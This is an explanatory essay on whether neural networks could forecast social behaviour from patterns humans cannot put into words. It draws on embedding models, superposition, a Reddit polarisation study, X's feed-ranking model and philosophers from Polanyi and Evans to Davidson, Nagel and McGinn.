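# Whether AI Could Predict Social Dynamics Through Patterns That Humans Cannot Put Into Words

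## The claim, and how a neural network represents social data

Social platforms record whom their users follow, which posts they answer or share, and how long they watch a video before scrolling away. Engineers use these records to train neural networks to predict what a user will do next. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers instead of rules written by a programmer. Training sets these numbers, and most of them have no label. This has led to the bolder idea that a network could predict social life from patterns that people have never noticed and could not put into words even if someone showed them where to look.

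Several claims sit inside that idea. Written out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. *Hidden regularity*: social outcomes contain regularities that models built from human concepts miss.
2. *Capture*: a trained network can capture those regularities.
3. *Inexpressibility*: the representation that carries them, meaning the internal numbers by which the network stands for something in its input, cannot be expressed in human concepts.

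If all three hold, a network could predict what people will do from patterns that no person could put into words. A "model built from human concepts" could be a sociologist's equation that uses age, income and number of friends, or a marketer's rule that posts with pictures are shared more widely.

Each premise can fail independently. Hidden regularity fails if an equation with five familiar variables forecasts as well as the network does. The network's internal workings might still be unreadable, but they would add no accuracy. Capture fails if the regularities exist but leave too few traces in the records for a network to learn them, or change faster than anyone can collect data about them. Inexpressibility fails if the network finds a new pattern and an analyst can name it after a month of study. The pattern would still be a discovery, and arguably a more useful one than a pattern nobody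 could describe.

Even strong evidence that a network's internal workings are hard to put into words is not evidence that it has found a hidden pattern in society. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues (2017) trained standard image networks on pictures whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels anyway. What they stored was surely hard to put into words, and it was useless for predicting the label of a new picture.

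### How numbers come to stand for people

A tiny model shows how the learning works. Each user and each post starts with two random numbers. To guess whether a user will repost a post, the program multiplies the user's first number by the post's first number, does the same with their second numbers, and adds the products. This sum, s, is the dot product of the two pairs. A standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns it into a probability.

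Suppose the user has (0.5, 0.2) and the post has (0.4, −0.1). Then s is 0.18, and the model gives a 54.5 per cent chance of a repost. In the data, the user did repost, so the prediction was too low by 0.455. Training adds that error times the post's pair to the user's pair, which becomes about (0.68, 0.15). (Engineers also multiply by a step size, set to 1 here for simplicity.) If the post's pair stays the same, the model now gives a 56.4 per cent chance of a repost. In practice, training also shifts the post's pair towards the user's in the same way.

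After billions of such steps, users who repost the same things end up close together because the steps moved them in the same directions, though no one labeled what they have in common. Each user, post or community now has an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space learned from data. The users in one region may well all be nurses, or all live in one time zone, but the program has no entry for "nurse". Those users are near one another because placing them there reduced the program's errors.

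The individual numbers in a user's pair have no meaning of their own in this model, which matters for the inexpressibility premise. Rotating the whole space, users and posts together, would change those numbers but leave every dot product, and so every prediction, the same. Their values depend on how the space happened to be oriented when training began, and training had no reason to put "age" in one number and "politics" in another. Directions and distances in the space are more likely to be meaningful.

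Larger networks have layers of units between the input and the prediction. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The units' outputs for a given input are called activations. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, so that training can adjust all the weights at once. Training reduces prediction error, as it does in the tiny model, but the added layers allow many more intermediate steps.

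### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

A neural network can store a concept in a local code or a distributed one. In a local code, each unit stands for one thing, such as football or cookery. In a distributed code, which Geoffrey Hinton described in a 1984 technical report, *Distributed Representations*, each thing corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. Ten on/off units can stand for only ten things in a local code, but they have 1,024 different patterns. A distributed code also gives the network a way to generalise, because similar things can have overlapping patterns, and what the network learns about one then partly applies to the others.

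Hinton followed this in 1986 with *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*. He trained a small network on two invented family trees, one English and one Italian, with twenty-four people in all. Given a person and a relation (Colin, aunt), the network had to produce the right relative. The input identified each person only by an arbitrary unit, and the network had to encode that person as a pattern over six units. Hinton found that one of the six had come to represent nationality, another generation, and another the branch of the family. He had not supplied these properties; the network learned them because they helped it predict the right relative.

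Hinton's experiment is the oldest one relevant to whether a network can find patterns that people cannot put into words, and its result counts against that premise. The network's seemingly anonymous code represented properties that everyone already had words for. This is weak evidence, though, because Hinton built the data from kinship relations, which left little else for the network to find.

A distributed code can also hold more properties than it has numbers. Suppose a model has only two numbers per user and three properties to keep track of: A, the user posts about football; B, the user is active after midnight; C, the user replies to strangers. The model can store each as a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

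A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The pair of numbers stored for a user is the sum of the directions of the user's properties. The reading for a property is the dot product of that pair with the property's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others, so the reading for A equals A minus half of B minus half of C.

| User's properties | Stored pair | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
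|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the two stored numbers combines more than one property. The first goes up with A and down with B and C, and the second goes up with B and down with C. The other properties distort each property's reading, and a user with all three looks the same as a user with none. The scheme works passably if the properties seldom occur together. If the model treats negative readings as zero, its readings for a user with only A are exactly right, and its readings for a user with A and B show both at half strength.

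In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on this kind of problem and found that the networks pack features this way when the features are rare enough. The researchers call this packing superposition. A feature here is a property that a model represents and uses, often identified with a direction in its space of activations.

A distributed representation can still be put into words. The code in the table looks opaque if you see only the two numbers, but a person who has the three directions can read it, with some error, in plain English. Superposition explains why looking at single units tends to be uninformative, and why researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders to recover directions. To support the inexpressibility premise, somebody would have to show that a direction matters to the predictions and that it resists naming.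 They would also have to specify what "resists" means, since having no word yet is a much weaker condition than being beyond any possible explanation.

### A map of Reddit

Waller and Anderson (2021), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, built a real social embedding from Reddit, a site made up of communities that each have their own topic. They used 5.1 billion comments made over fourteen years in about 10,000 communities. The method uses only which users commented in which communities, not what they wrote, and it learns much as the tiny model above does. Training pulls a community and a user together when the pair occurs in the record and pushes them apart when the pair is a random one, so communities that share many commenters end up close to each other.

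This gives each community a vector, but not a partisan score. To get a partisan axis, Waller and Anderson started with two communities whose leanings are obvious from their names, r/democrats and r/Conservative, and subtracted one vector from the other. These two communities also differ in ways unrelated to party, so an algorithm searched for more pairs of similar communities that differ in nearly the same direction, and they averaged the differences. A community's partisan score is its position along this averaged direction. They built age and gender axes the same way, starting with r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups for age, and r/AskMen and r/AskWomen for gender.

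A community about trucks or knitting, where politics hardly comes up, gets a partisan score based only on who else its members talk to. This supports the argument about hidden patterns, because the embedding evidently holds social information that nobody typed in. But the method also counts against the argument, because every axis in the study starts from a pair of communities that people had already named, so the readings come out in human terms.

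Removing three axes from a hundred-dimensional space leaves ninety-seven independent directions. Some of them would probably turn out to be dull and easy to name, such as language, time zone or an old dispute between moderators, and some would be noise. A few might be real regularities in how people sort themselves that no one has thought to describe. The study doesn't show which are which, because Waller and Anderson wanted to measure polarisation. Their embedding also describes recorded behaviour rather than forecasting it, so a direction could be real and interesting without helping anyone predict next month.

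### The ranking model at X

Feed-ranking systems forecast at scale, and one large platform has made a good part of its system public. In January 2026, X (formerly Twitter) released code for its "For You" feed, along with a README file that explains it. The ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model by Elon Musk's company xAI.

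The README of *Phoenix* describes three inputs: an embedding for the user, a sequence of embeddings for the user's history, and embeddings for the candidate posts. The history covers posts, their authors, what the user did with each post, and where in the product it happened. The program looks up embeddings by using several hash functions, which are fixed scrambling rules, to turn an identifier into positions in a table, and then reading the learned numbers stored there. An earlier stage selects the candidates from millions of posts by taking the dot product of a user vector with post vectors, the same operation as in the model with two numbers.

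For each candidate post, the model estimates the probability of each of fifteen actions. Most are welcome to the author, such as like, reply, repost, quote, share and follow, but four are not: "not interested", mute, block and report. A separate step multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for the unwelcome actions, and adds up the results.

X claims that with this design, "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." Engineers use "feature" differently here, to mean an input variable that somebody designed. The 2023 system had many of them. Its repository, *the-algorithm*, included one component that computed each user's reputation and another that counted things like how many of the accounts you follow had liked a certain person's posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, which reconstructs the older pipeline,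 reports that the ranking model took several thousand features as input. Phoenix replaces these features, which reflected human guesses about what matters, with learned embeddings and a raw history of actions.

Further down, the same README makes the narrower claim that there is no manual feature engineering "for content relevance". This is more accurate, because people still make many decisions around the model. They chose the fifteen actions, and they set and change the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X reduced the weight for replies from 13.5 to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives a like a weight of 0.5, but it is a third party's AI-assisted reading of the August code, so it should be treated with some care. With these weights, a 10 per cent chance of a like raises a post's score as much as a 1 per cent chance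 of a reply.

Other rules lower the scores of an author's second and third posts in the same feed and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, muted keywords, blocked authors, spam and gore. The README for the 15 May update still includes the sentence about eliminating every hand-engineered feature, but the update added engagement counts, scores for mutual follows, and classifiers for spam and policy violations to the surrounding system (X, 2026). It is unclear from the README whether these additions feed the ranking model. Kumari reported in August, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, that X has kept private the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so outsiders cannot check everything.

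This supports the three premises only partly. The model predicts outcomes that anyone can understand, such as "this user will reply to this post", but it bases those predictions on a large set of learned numbers. The README doesn't compare the new model's accuracy with that of the old features, so it gives no evidence that the features had been missing anything. The benefit X names is simpler data pipelines and serving infrastructure, which would be reason enough to switch even if both systems predicted equally well. X also didn't label its embeddings, but that is little evidence that what they represent can't be put into words. With the May update, X released a small trained version, with 256 numbers per embedding and two transformer layers, so researchers can at least examine a model of the same design.

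### One act, one cascade, a whole network

Phoenix predicts what one user will do with one post. X masks the candidate posts from each other inside the transformer, so a post's score cannot depend on which others are in the batch. The changes that Musk announced in October 2026 also concern what an individual user does, in this case how long the user will look at a post and whether they will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* could not establish whether these changes had been rolled out.

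"Predicting social dynamics" usually suggests predicting something larger than individual acts. It might mean forecasting a cascade, the chain of reshares through which one item spreads over a network, or the state of a whole network, such as how far its users have split into political camps. A model that predicts individual acts well won't necessarily predict either of these well.

A toy calculation shows why this is true of cascades. Suppose that everyone who reshares a post puts it in front of 100 new people, each of whom reshares it with a probability of 0.9 per cent. Each reshare then leads on average to 0.9 more, and the expected size of the whole cascade, counting the original post, is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If the probability rises to 0.99 per cent, the expected size is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Even slightly above 1 per cent, the formula no longer applies, because some cascades keep going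 until they run out of people. A model that is off by a tenth of a percentage point about each user is excellent for ordering a feed but may be useless for forecasting cascades. Real networks are much less uniform than this, which mostly makes forecasting harder. How accurate such forecasts can get in practice is an empirical question.

A whole network can sometimes be easier to forecast than the people in it. If a million users each have a 1 per cent chance of reposting something today, independently of one another, the total will be about 10,000, give or take a hundred, even though no one could say which users will repost. This result depends on the users acting independently. If they copy each other, their individual variations no longer cancel out, and the total can vary as much as the size of a cascade.

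So each premise has to be specific to a level. There could be hidden regularities in what individuals click on but no useful ones in which posts become popular, or the reverse, and a network's record at one level is weak evidence about another. Waller and Anderson found, for example, that Reddit polarised sharply around the 2016 US presidential election, yet few individual users had moved towards an extreme. The shift came disproportionately from new users. A model that perfectly forecast every act of every existing user would have missed much of it, because the people responsible had not yet joined.

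## What it means that a pattern cannot be expressed in human concepts

Any pattern in a trained network can be described as arithmetic. Anyone who has the weights can write out each multiplication and addition that leads from an input to a prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this record the "straightforward explanation". (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps by which a network computes its output.) The record is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, though they add that it is usually a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Multiplication and addition are human concepts, so the premise that a network's patterns cannot be expressed in human concepts is, taken literally, false for every trained network.

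People who say a pattern cannot be expressed in human concepts presumably mean that nobody can express it in a way people can use. That could be true in at least five ways, some of them ordinary.

### Five degrees

- *Unnamed*: no word exists for the pattern, but a short description does. An example would be "people who post less in the month after moving house".
- *Teachable*: no description exists yet, but people can learn from examples to tell which cases fit.
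- *Unwieldy*: a description exists, but it is too long for anyone to hold in mind.
- *Pointable*: people can only point at the pattern, as in "whatever raises unit 3,041".
- *Alien*: no human could ever understand the pattern.

Many patterns have no name, and different languages leave different ones unnamed. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which it explains in English as a sense of warmth, cosiness and sometimes friendship in company. English has no single word for this, but English speakers can understand the idea from one sentence.

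Naming a pattern also doesn't guarantee that people have expressed it. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) says that people and machines can communicate only if concepts with the same name have the same meaning, or nearly the same. Suppose an analyst labels a direction in a network "nurse" because most of the users who score high on it are nurses. If the direction also picks out bakers and night porters, the network may be tracking shift work, and the label will mislead readers.

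"Unnamed", "teachable" and "pointable" describe how well people currently understand a pattern, so a pattern can move between them. An analyst who can only point at unit 3,041 may later realise that it responds to people who have just moved house. "Alien" is a claim about what people could ever do, which their failures so far cannot prove. "Unwieldy" falls between these, because a long description may have a short equivalent that nobody has found.

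### Machine concepts and human concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_M for the set of concepts that a machine understands and C_H for the set that a human interpreter understands. A machine concept is a distinction that a model draws and uses in its computation. The machine and the human share the concepts in C_M ∩ C_H, while C_M \ C_H contains the machine concepts that the human does not natively have. A smaller set within C_M \ C_H, called C_A, contains the alien concepts, which are beyond human understanding and also matter to the model's computation.

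| Degree | What people can do with the pattern | Place in the notation |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Explain it in a sentence | In C_H or just outside it |
| Teachable | Sort new cases after seeing examples | Outside C_H, not in C_A |
| Unwieldy | Work out each case from a written rule | Outside C_H; in C_A only if written aids don't count |
| Pointable | Run the network and read off the unit | Outside C_H; perhaps in C_A |
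| Alien | Nothing that amounts to understanding | In C_A |

The notation marks alien concepts (C_A) clearly, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi need because they want to ask whether C_A is small enough for their field to succeed. It puts everything else outside C_H in one region, so a pattern that a student could learn in an afternoon and a rule with ten thousand clauses both count as machine concepts that people don't have yet.

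Even the boundary of C_A depends on which of two wordings you follow. Alien concepts are "effectively untranslatable into Human-concept terms" in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's text, but "fundamentally incomprehensible to humans" in the caption to their diagram. A pattern that people can learn only from examples fits the first wording but not the second. The table uses the second, because it would be odd to call a concept alien when people have it. Unwieldy patterns are harder to place, but most would probably fall outside C_A, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi are willing to give the human plenty of time, memory devices and other tools.

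It also matters whose concepts C_H contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives an example from David Marr's theory of vision, in which early visual processing registers "zero-crossings", a technical notion used to explain how the eye finds edges. Vision scientists have this concept, but most people who can see do not. A network that forecasts social behaviour might likewise use a distinction that only a few demographers would recognise. For the inexpressibility premise, C_H should contain whatever at least one person understands, because otherwise the premise would be true whenever the engineers hadn't asked the right specialist.

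Hewitt and colleagues draw the same two circles, which they label M and H. They assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and they expect differences even where the circles seem to overlap. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative in tone. Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept sentiment_M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. In 2016, the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in the second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move may have been based on a general concept that people do not yet understand.

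Hewitt and colleagues openly assume, without trying to prove it, that humans and machines have differing concepts. This seems plausible, but it supports a much weaker claim than inexpressibility, since two people from different trades also have differing concepts. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any machine concept may be describable in ordinary language, though perhaps only at length and awkwardly. They object that such descriptions are inconvenient, and they propose coining new words instead. They describe certain chess concepts, which grandmasters learned from a machine, as "alien, but learnable". That would be a contradiction under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, so the meaning of "alien" needs checking each time it appears in this literature.

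### Twenty accounts

A description can be too long to be useful. Suppose that 20 accounts each either share a post or don't, and that whether the post trends depends only on which of them share it. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible combinations of sharers, and a rule for predicting whether the post trends has to give a yes or a no for each one.

One such rule is "an odd number shared it", which is easy to state and apply but very hard to notice. Suppose each account shares half of all posts, independently of the others. Then the posts that account 7 shared trend half the time, and so do the posts it didn't share. The same is true of any group of up to 19 accounts, because an account outside the group can always flip the answer. An analyst who looked for correlations between trending and particular accounts, or groups of up to 19, would find none and would probably conclude that trending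 was random.

Once somebody suggests the rule, checking it is easy. A wrong rule that predicts each post correctly half the time would get 20 in a row right only about once in a million tries. So this pattern would satisfy the hidden regularity premise very well, but it would not support the claim that some patterns cannot be expressed in human concepts.

Someone could make a different rule by tossing a coin for each of the 1,048,576 combinations and writing down the results. Stating this rule may require the whole list. Reading the list aloud at one entry a second would take about 12 days.

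The description length of a rule is the length of the shortest description from which someone could reproduce the rule exactly. The coin-toss list takes 1,048,576 bits, one for each yes-or-no entry, while "an odd number shared it" takes a couple of hundred. A cleverer way of writing such a list would hardly ever make it much shorter. There are 2^1,048,576 different rules but fewer than 2^1,048,566 descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter than the list, and each description can describe only one rule. So fewer than one rule in 1,024 has a description that saves more than ten bits.

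Coining a word doesn't help either. If people agreed to call the coin-toss rule "florp", then "the post was florp" would be a short sentence, but the dictionary entry for "florp" would have over a million items. A new word is enough only when a pattern can be defined briefly but has no name yet.

The coin-toss rule is a bad model of what a network might find in society because no network could learn it from a sample. A network trained on half of the combinations would predict about half of the others correctly. It could only memorise the combinations it was given, as networks trained on random labels do. To predict new cases, a network needs regularities, and a regularity allows a description shorter than the full list of cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as this kind of compressibility.

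Shorter than a million entries is still not short, and the cases that matter for the premise are in the middle. Give each of the 20 accounts a weight, and give a weight to each of the 190 pairs as well. Add up the weights of the accounts and pairs that shared the post, and predict that it will trend if the total is above zero. This rule has 210 numbers. A network could learn it from far fewer than a million posts, and anyone with a spreadsheet could apply it. Each part of it is in plain human terms, such as "accounts 7 and 12 both shared this". But I doubt whether

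 anyone could keep all 210 weights in mind and see from them what sort of post is about to trend.

People run into this limit whatever language they use. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) notes that a formal language lets you combine concepts without end (small and round and red, and so on), but people's limited computational resources restrict how complex a description they can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a looser requirement, that the length of a human-understandable explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the network. An explanation whose length grew as the square root of that number would meet this requirement, but for a network with a trillion parameters it would have a million items, far too many for anyone to take in.

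A description can be short without helping people understand what it describes. A zip file is shorter than the original file, but it generally doesn't help anyone understand what the file contains.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described a case much like the 210 weights. He imagined a map of the human body made of a thousand thin slices. A student who memorised the slices would have data that fully determine where every organ lies, he argued, but would still lack the surgeon's grasp of how the organs fit together, which he called ineffable. Thornton (2020), in *tacit knowledge*, finds this surprising, because if the slices and information about how they connect fix the arrangement, they would seem to put the surgeon's knowledge into explicit form. Thornton seems right that they express the arrangement. Polanyi still has a point about the student, who has a complete description but can't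 yet use it to find the liver, and an unwieldy pattern leaves everyone in that position.

### Skills that people cannot explain

Philosophers use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't put into words. Polanyi's best-known remark is that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing* (1962) he observes that he can ride a bicycle or swim but can't explain how he keeps his balance or stays afloat. People also recognise a face among thousands and usually can't say how.

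These cases show that people can use patterns they cannot describe. So if people cannot describe a network's pattern, that alone does not make it stranger than the patterns they use to recognize a familiar face.

Some tacit skills are also easier to describe than their reputation suggests. A favourite example is chick-sexing, the sorting of day-old chicks by sex. Thornton notes that the theory behind the method was simple and that learners often used diagrams until the skill became second nature, though one well-known account implies that even the experts couldn't explain how they did it. The skill was still hard to acquire. Thornton reports that after four to six weeks of training a new sexer might sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95 per cent accuracy, and that years of practice could bring this to over 1,000 an hour at 98 per cent.

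Teaching by example can leave the learner with a different rule from the one the teacher meant, and this weakness matters more with machines. Polanyi argued that defining a word by pointing at an instance "conceals a gap", which the learner has to bridge by an intelligent effort. Thornton discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add two and does so correctly up to 1,000. The pupil then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. His answers up to 1,000 fit both the teacher's rule and his own.

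A similar problem can arise with the 20 accounts. Suppose each example post was shared by zero, one or two of them, and only the posts with one sharer trended. A person would naturally conclude that a post trends when exactly one account shares it, but a network might have learned that a post trends when an odd number of accounts share it. The two rules agree on every example but disagree on a post shared by three accounts. Human teachers and pupils mostly avoid such mix-ups because they tend to generalize from examples in the same way. A person and a network may not, so an analyst who claims to have learned a machine concept from examples should be tested on cases unlike those examples.

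### Colours finer than words

Colour seems to be a clearer case of something that goes beyond human concepts. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans took it to be obvious that people can tell apart more shades than they have colour concepts for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two paint chips, red27 and red29. A person can see that they differ, but has only the concept "red" for both. Philosophers who follow Evans conclude that perception has nonconceptual content, which means it represents the world in ways that don't depend on the perceiver's concepts.

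John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that Evans had considered only general concepts, such as "red" or "lime". A person looking at the chip can also think "that shade". This is a demonstrative concept, which picks out its object by pointing at it, and it is exactly as fine-grained as the experience. After critics objected that "that shade" contains the general concept of a shade, McDowell changed the phrase to "coloured thus" (Bermúdez and Cahen 2024, *Notes to Nonconceptual Mental Content*).

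For McDowell, a person who says "that shade" has a concept of the shade only if they can still recognize it after the chip has gone, even if only for a short time. *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (Kelly, 2001) argues that people can see a shade without meeting this requirement. Kelly imagines someone who reliably sees that two greens are different when they are side by side. An experimenter then shows this person one of the greens ten times, each time asking whether it is the one that was on the left. The person says yes five times and no five times. By McDowell's standard, the person has no concept of that green, even though they saw it clearly. Kelly thinks this is common, and that it is familiar to anyone who has dropped two similar paint chips and tried to remember which one they preferred.

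In McDowell's defence, Bill Brewer has suggested revising the requirement, and other philosophers doubt that demonstrative concepts need it at all. Connolly, in *Does Perception Outstrip Our Concepts in Fineness of Grain?*, defends, without relying on demonstrative concepts like "that shade", the view that people perceive only the colours they have concepts for. Loosening the requirement wouldn't answer another objection. You have to see the colour before you can point to it, so the pointing can't give the experience its content. Brewer replies that the experience and the demonstrative thought are the same thing, so neither has to come first.

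The dispute is still open, but the inexpressibility premise doesn't depend on its outcome. Both sides agree that people see these shades, so neither considers them alien. Computer screens commonly specify a colour with three numbers from 0 to 255, which gives 16,777,216 codes. Most shades on a screen therefore have a short, exact description but no everyday name. Most people can't picture a shade from its code and need to see it on the screen.

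### Whether pointing counts as expressing

If "that shade" expresses a colour, then "whatever raises unit 3,041" might seem to express a machine concept. People could then express everything a network represents without understanding any of it, because every unit has a number and an analyst can specify any direction by listing its coordinates. The inexpressibility premise would be trivially false.

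McDowell's own standard rules this out. In a passage that Kelly quotes, two people each want a room painted the shade of a rose they once saw. One remembers the colour, while the other remembers only the day they saw the rose. Only the first has the shade itself in mind, because the second has just a description that the shade happens to fit. An analyst who knows only unit 3,041's number is like the second person.

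The analyst can do better by reading the posts that activate the unit most and learning to see what they have in common. Kelly's test then works quite well as a practical test. A tester shows the analyst 20 new posts, half of which activate the unit, and asks which ones do, without letting the analyst run the network. Someone tossing a coin for each post would get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time. An analyst who repeatedly scores that well, including on unusual posts, has learned the distinction even if they can't describe it, so the pattern is now teachable rather than only pointable.

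Hewitt and colleagues similarly distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it. Referring is useful even without understanding, because a researcher who can only point to unit 3,041 can still switch it off and measure how much worse the forecasts get. That would show whether the pattern matters to the predictions.

But counting this as expression would hide what the researcher can't do. They can't apply the concept to a new post without the network, or easily carry it over to a retrained model, where unit 3,041 may respond to something else. They also can't say that the unit has made a mistake, because the concept would be defined as whatever raises it. Wittgenstein gave a similar example of a man who says he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it, which he could do at any height.

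People often use words they can't explain. Kelly mentions Fred, a stock character in philosophy, who believes that arthritis can affect the thigh. On a common view, Fred still has the concept of arthritis, because he means by the word whatever doctors mean by it, and doctors can correct him. The network can supply another reading of unit 3,041 for another post, but nobody can correct the researcher about the unit until some person learns to recognise what it responds to.

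## Whether a concept could lie beyond all human understanding

An analyst who can't work out what a unit in a neural network responds to may only need better examples or more time. Calling the unit's pattern alien means claiming that no one could ever understand it, even with both. Philosophers argued about similar claims long before large neural networks existed, usually in discussions of remote languages or superior minds.

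### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make sense of a completely alien system of concepts. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Having concepts goes with having a language, so two groups have different systems of concepts only if they cannot translate each other's languages.
2. To recognise a completely alien system, people would have to find a language that was largely true but that they could not translate.
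3. People have no grasp of what it is for foreign sentences to be true apart from translating them.
4. So the idea of a completely alien system is empty.

The link between truth and translation comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. His test requires a theory of truth for German, written in English, to yield a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white" for every German sentence. The second half of each statement translates the German sentence, so nobody could write it for an untranslatable language.

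Davidson also considered a way round this. Suppose people can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian would then seem to be a language with alien concepts. Davidson asked how anyone would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian might tell us so, but then we would wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian's words correctly.

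None of this transfers easily to a network that ranks posts, because such a network has no sentences and asserts nothing. If concepts require a language, it has no concepts at all. But a machine concept is only a distinction that a model uses, which doesn't require a language. Engineers also have evidence that Davidson's observer lacks, because they can delete a direction and see whether the forecasts get worse, even if nobody can translate that direction.

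A weaker form of Davidson's point still holds, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Deleting a direction tests whether the model uses the information. To test the other two conditions, researchers need to know which inputs have the property, and they wouldn't know this for an alien property. They could show that the direction helps with forecasts without being able to show what it represents.

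### Whether partial translation rescues Davidson

An alien concept in a network would probably sit among many familiar ones, so translation would fail only in part. Davidson accepted that one language may have a predicate with no match in another. He thought people can make sense of such a gap when it is local and both languages pick out the same objects. X's ranking model and its engineers deal with the same users, posts and replies. If the model drew one distinction among those users that matched none of the engineers' concepts, that would be the sort of gap Davidson allowed.

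Davidson had a separate argument about partial failure. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands.) Your friend may have misjudged the boat, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. Davidson argued that to interpret anyone, you have to assume they are right about most things. Even then, no general principle or evidence can force you to say that a remaining difference is in their concepts rather than their beliefs. He concluded that nobody could be in a position to judge that others have radically different concepts.

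The direction labelled "nurse" that also picks out bakers and night porters is a similar case. The network may be mistaking these people for nurses, or it may be correctly recognising shift workers. Researchers could test this by replacing the direction with an accurate record of who is a nurse and rerunning the forecasts. If the forecasts got worse, including the bakers was probably not a mistake. This test would give an interpreter more evidence than usual, but it works here because people already have the concepts of a nurse and a shift worker.

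Partial translation therefore preserves Davidson's conclusion about wholesale difference, but it leaves room for a single unmatched distinction, which a believer in alien concepts needs. That believer must also show that humans could not learn the distinction. English speakers can learn what *gezelligheid* means, and nothing in the argument about yawls shows that a network's distinction would be harder to learn.

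### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel argued against Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) reconstructs Nagel's target as the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. Here "could" covers things we can learn to think about, as someone who has never seen snow can learn to think about snow, but not things that would require dramatically better mental faculties than ours.

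Nagel replied with an analogy. People whose mental age stays at nine can never conceive some things that other adults can. Similarly, there could be beings whose understanding exceeds that of other adults by as much, and they might conceive things that we never could.

The analogy makes the limit easy to imagine. Edward thinks it explains why such a limit seems natural, but doesn't answer a philosopher who has a reason to reject the natural view. Davidson had such a reason, based on Tarski's account of truth, and Nagel didn't discuss it. Edward compares Nagel's approach to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive.

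Edward then gives a better example. A child who knows how to play chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves and show this on the board, but the child still can't follow. Further tests show that the child can follow such explanations only in simple positions and will never follow the harder ones. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child has, such as king and move.

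This shows that a person's language can express a truth that the person could never grasp. Edward uses this distinction to defend Davidson, who could accept that superior beings know things we can't conceive. Their statements would translate into English, but no English speaker could follow the translation.

The chess example gives less support to the idea of alien concepts, because the child isn't missing a concept. The pattern is unwieldy because its explanation is too involved for the child. The same could be true of people and networks, since a network's arithmetic also uses only operations that people know. An argument from the gap between children and adults has to show that children lack some concepts that adults have, and that adults in turn lack concepts that a more capable mind would have.

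### McGinn's closed minds

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. The property can still be real. Electrons exist, for example, even though monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron.

McGinn's argument that some things may lie beyond human understanding starts from biology. Minds evolved, as bodies did, and different minds have different strengths and blind spots. He imagines a mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do, with every idea copied from something perceived. This mind could never form the concept of an atom, because nobody perceives atoms. It might notice that the behaviour of matter needs explaining but remain puzzled for ever. Human minds don't have that particular limit, but they must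 work on some principles, and McGinn sees no guarantee that those principles allow them to solve every problem.

McGinn recognises that this establishes only a possibility. His own candidate is the property of the brain that explains consciousness, and he calls the long failure to find it "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". His paper also includes a reason for caution, since he concedes that John Locke now looks wrong to have believed that the true science of matter was permanently beyond people.

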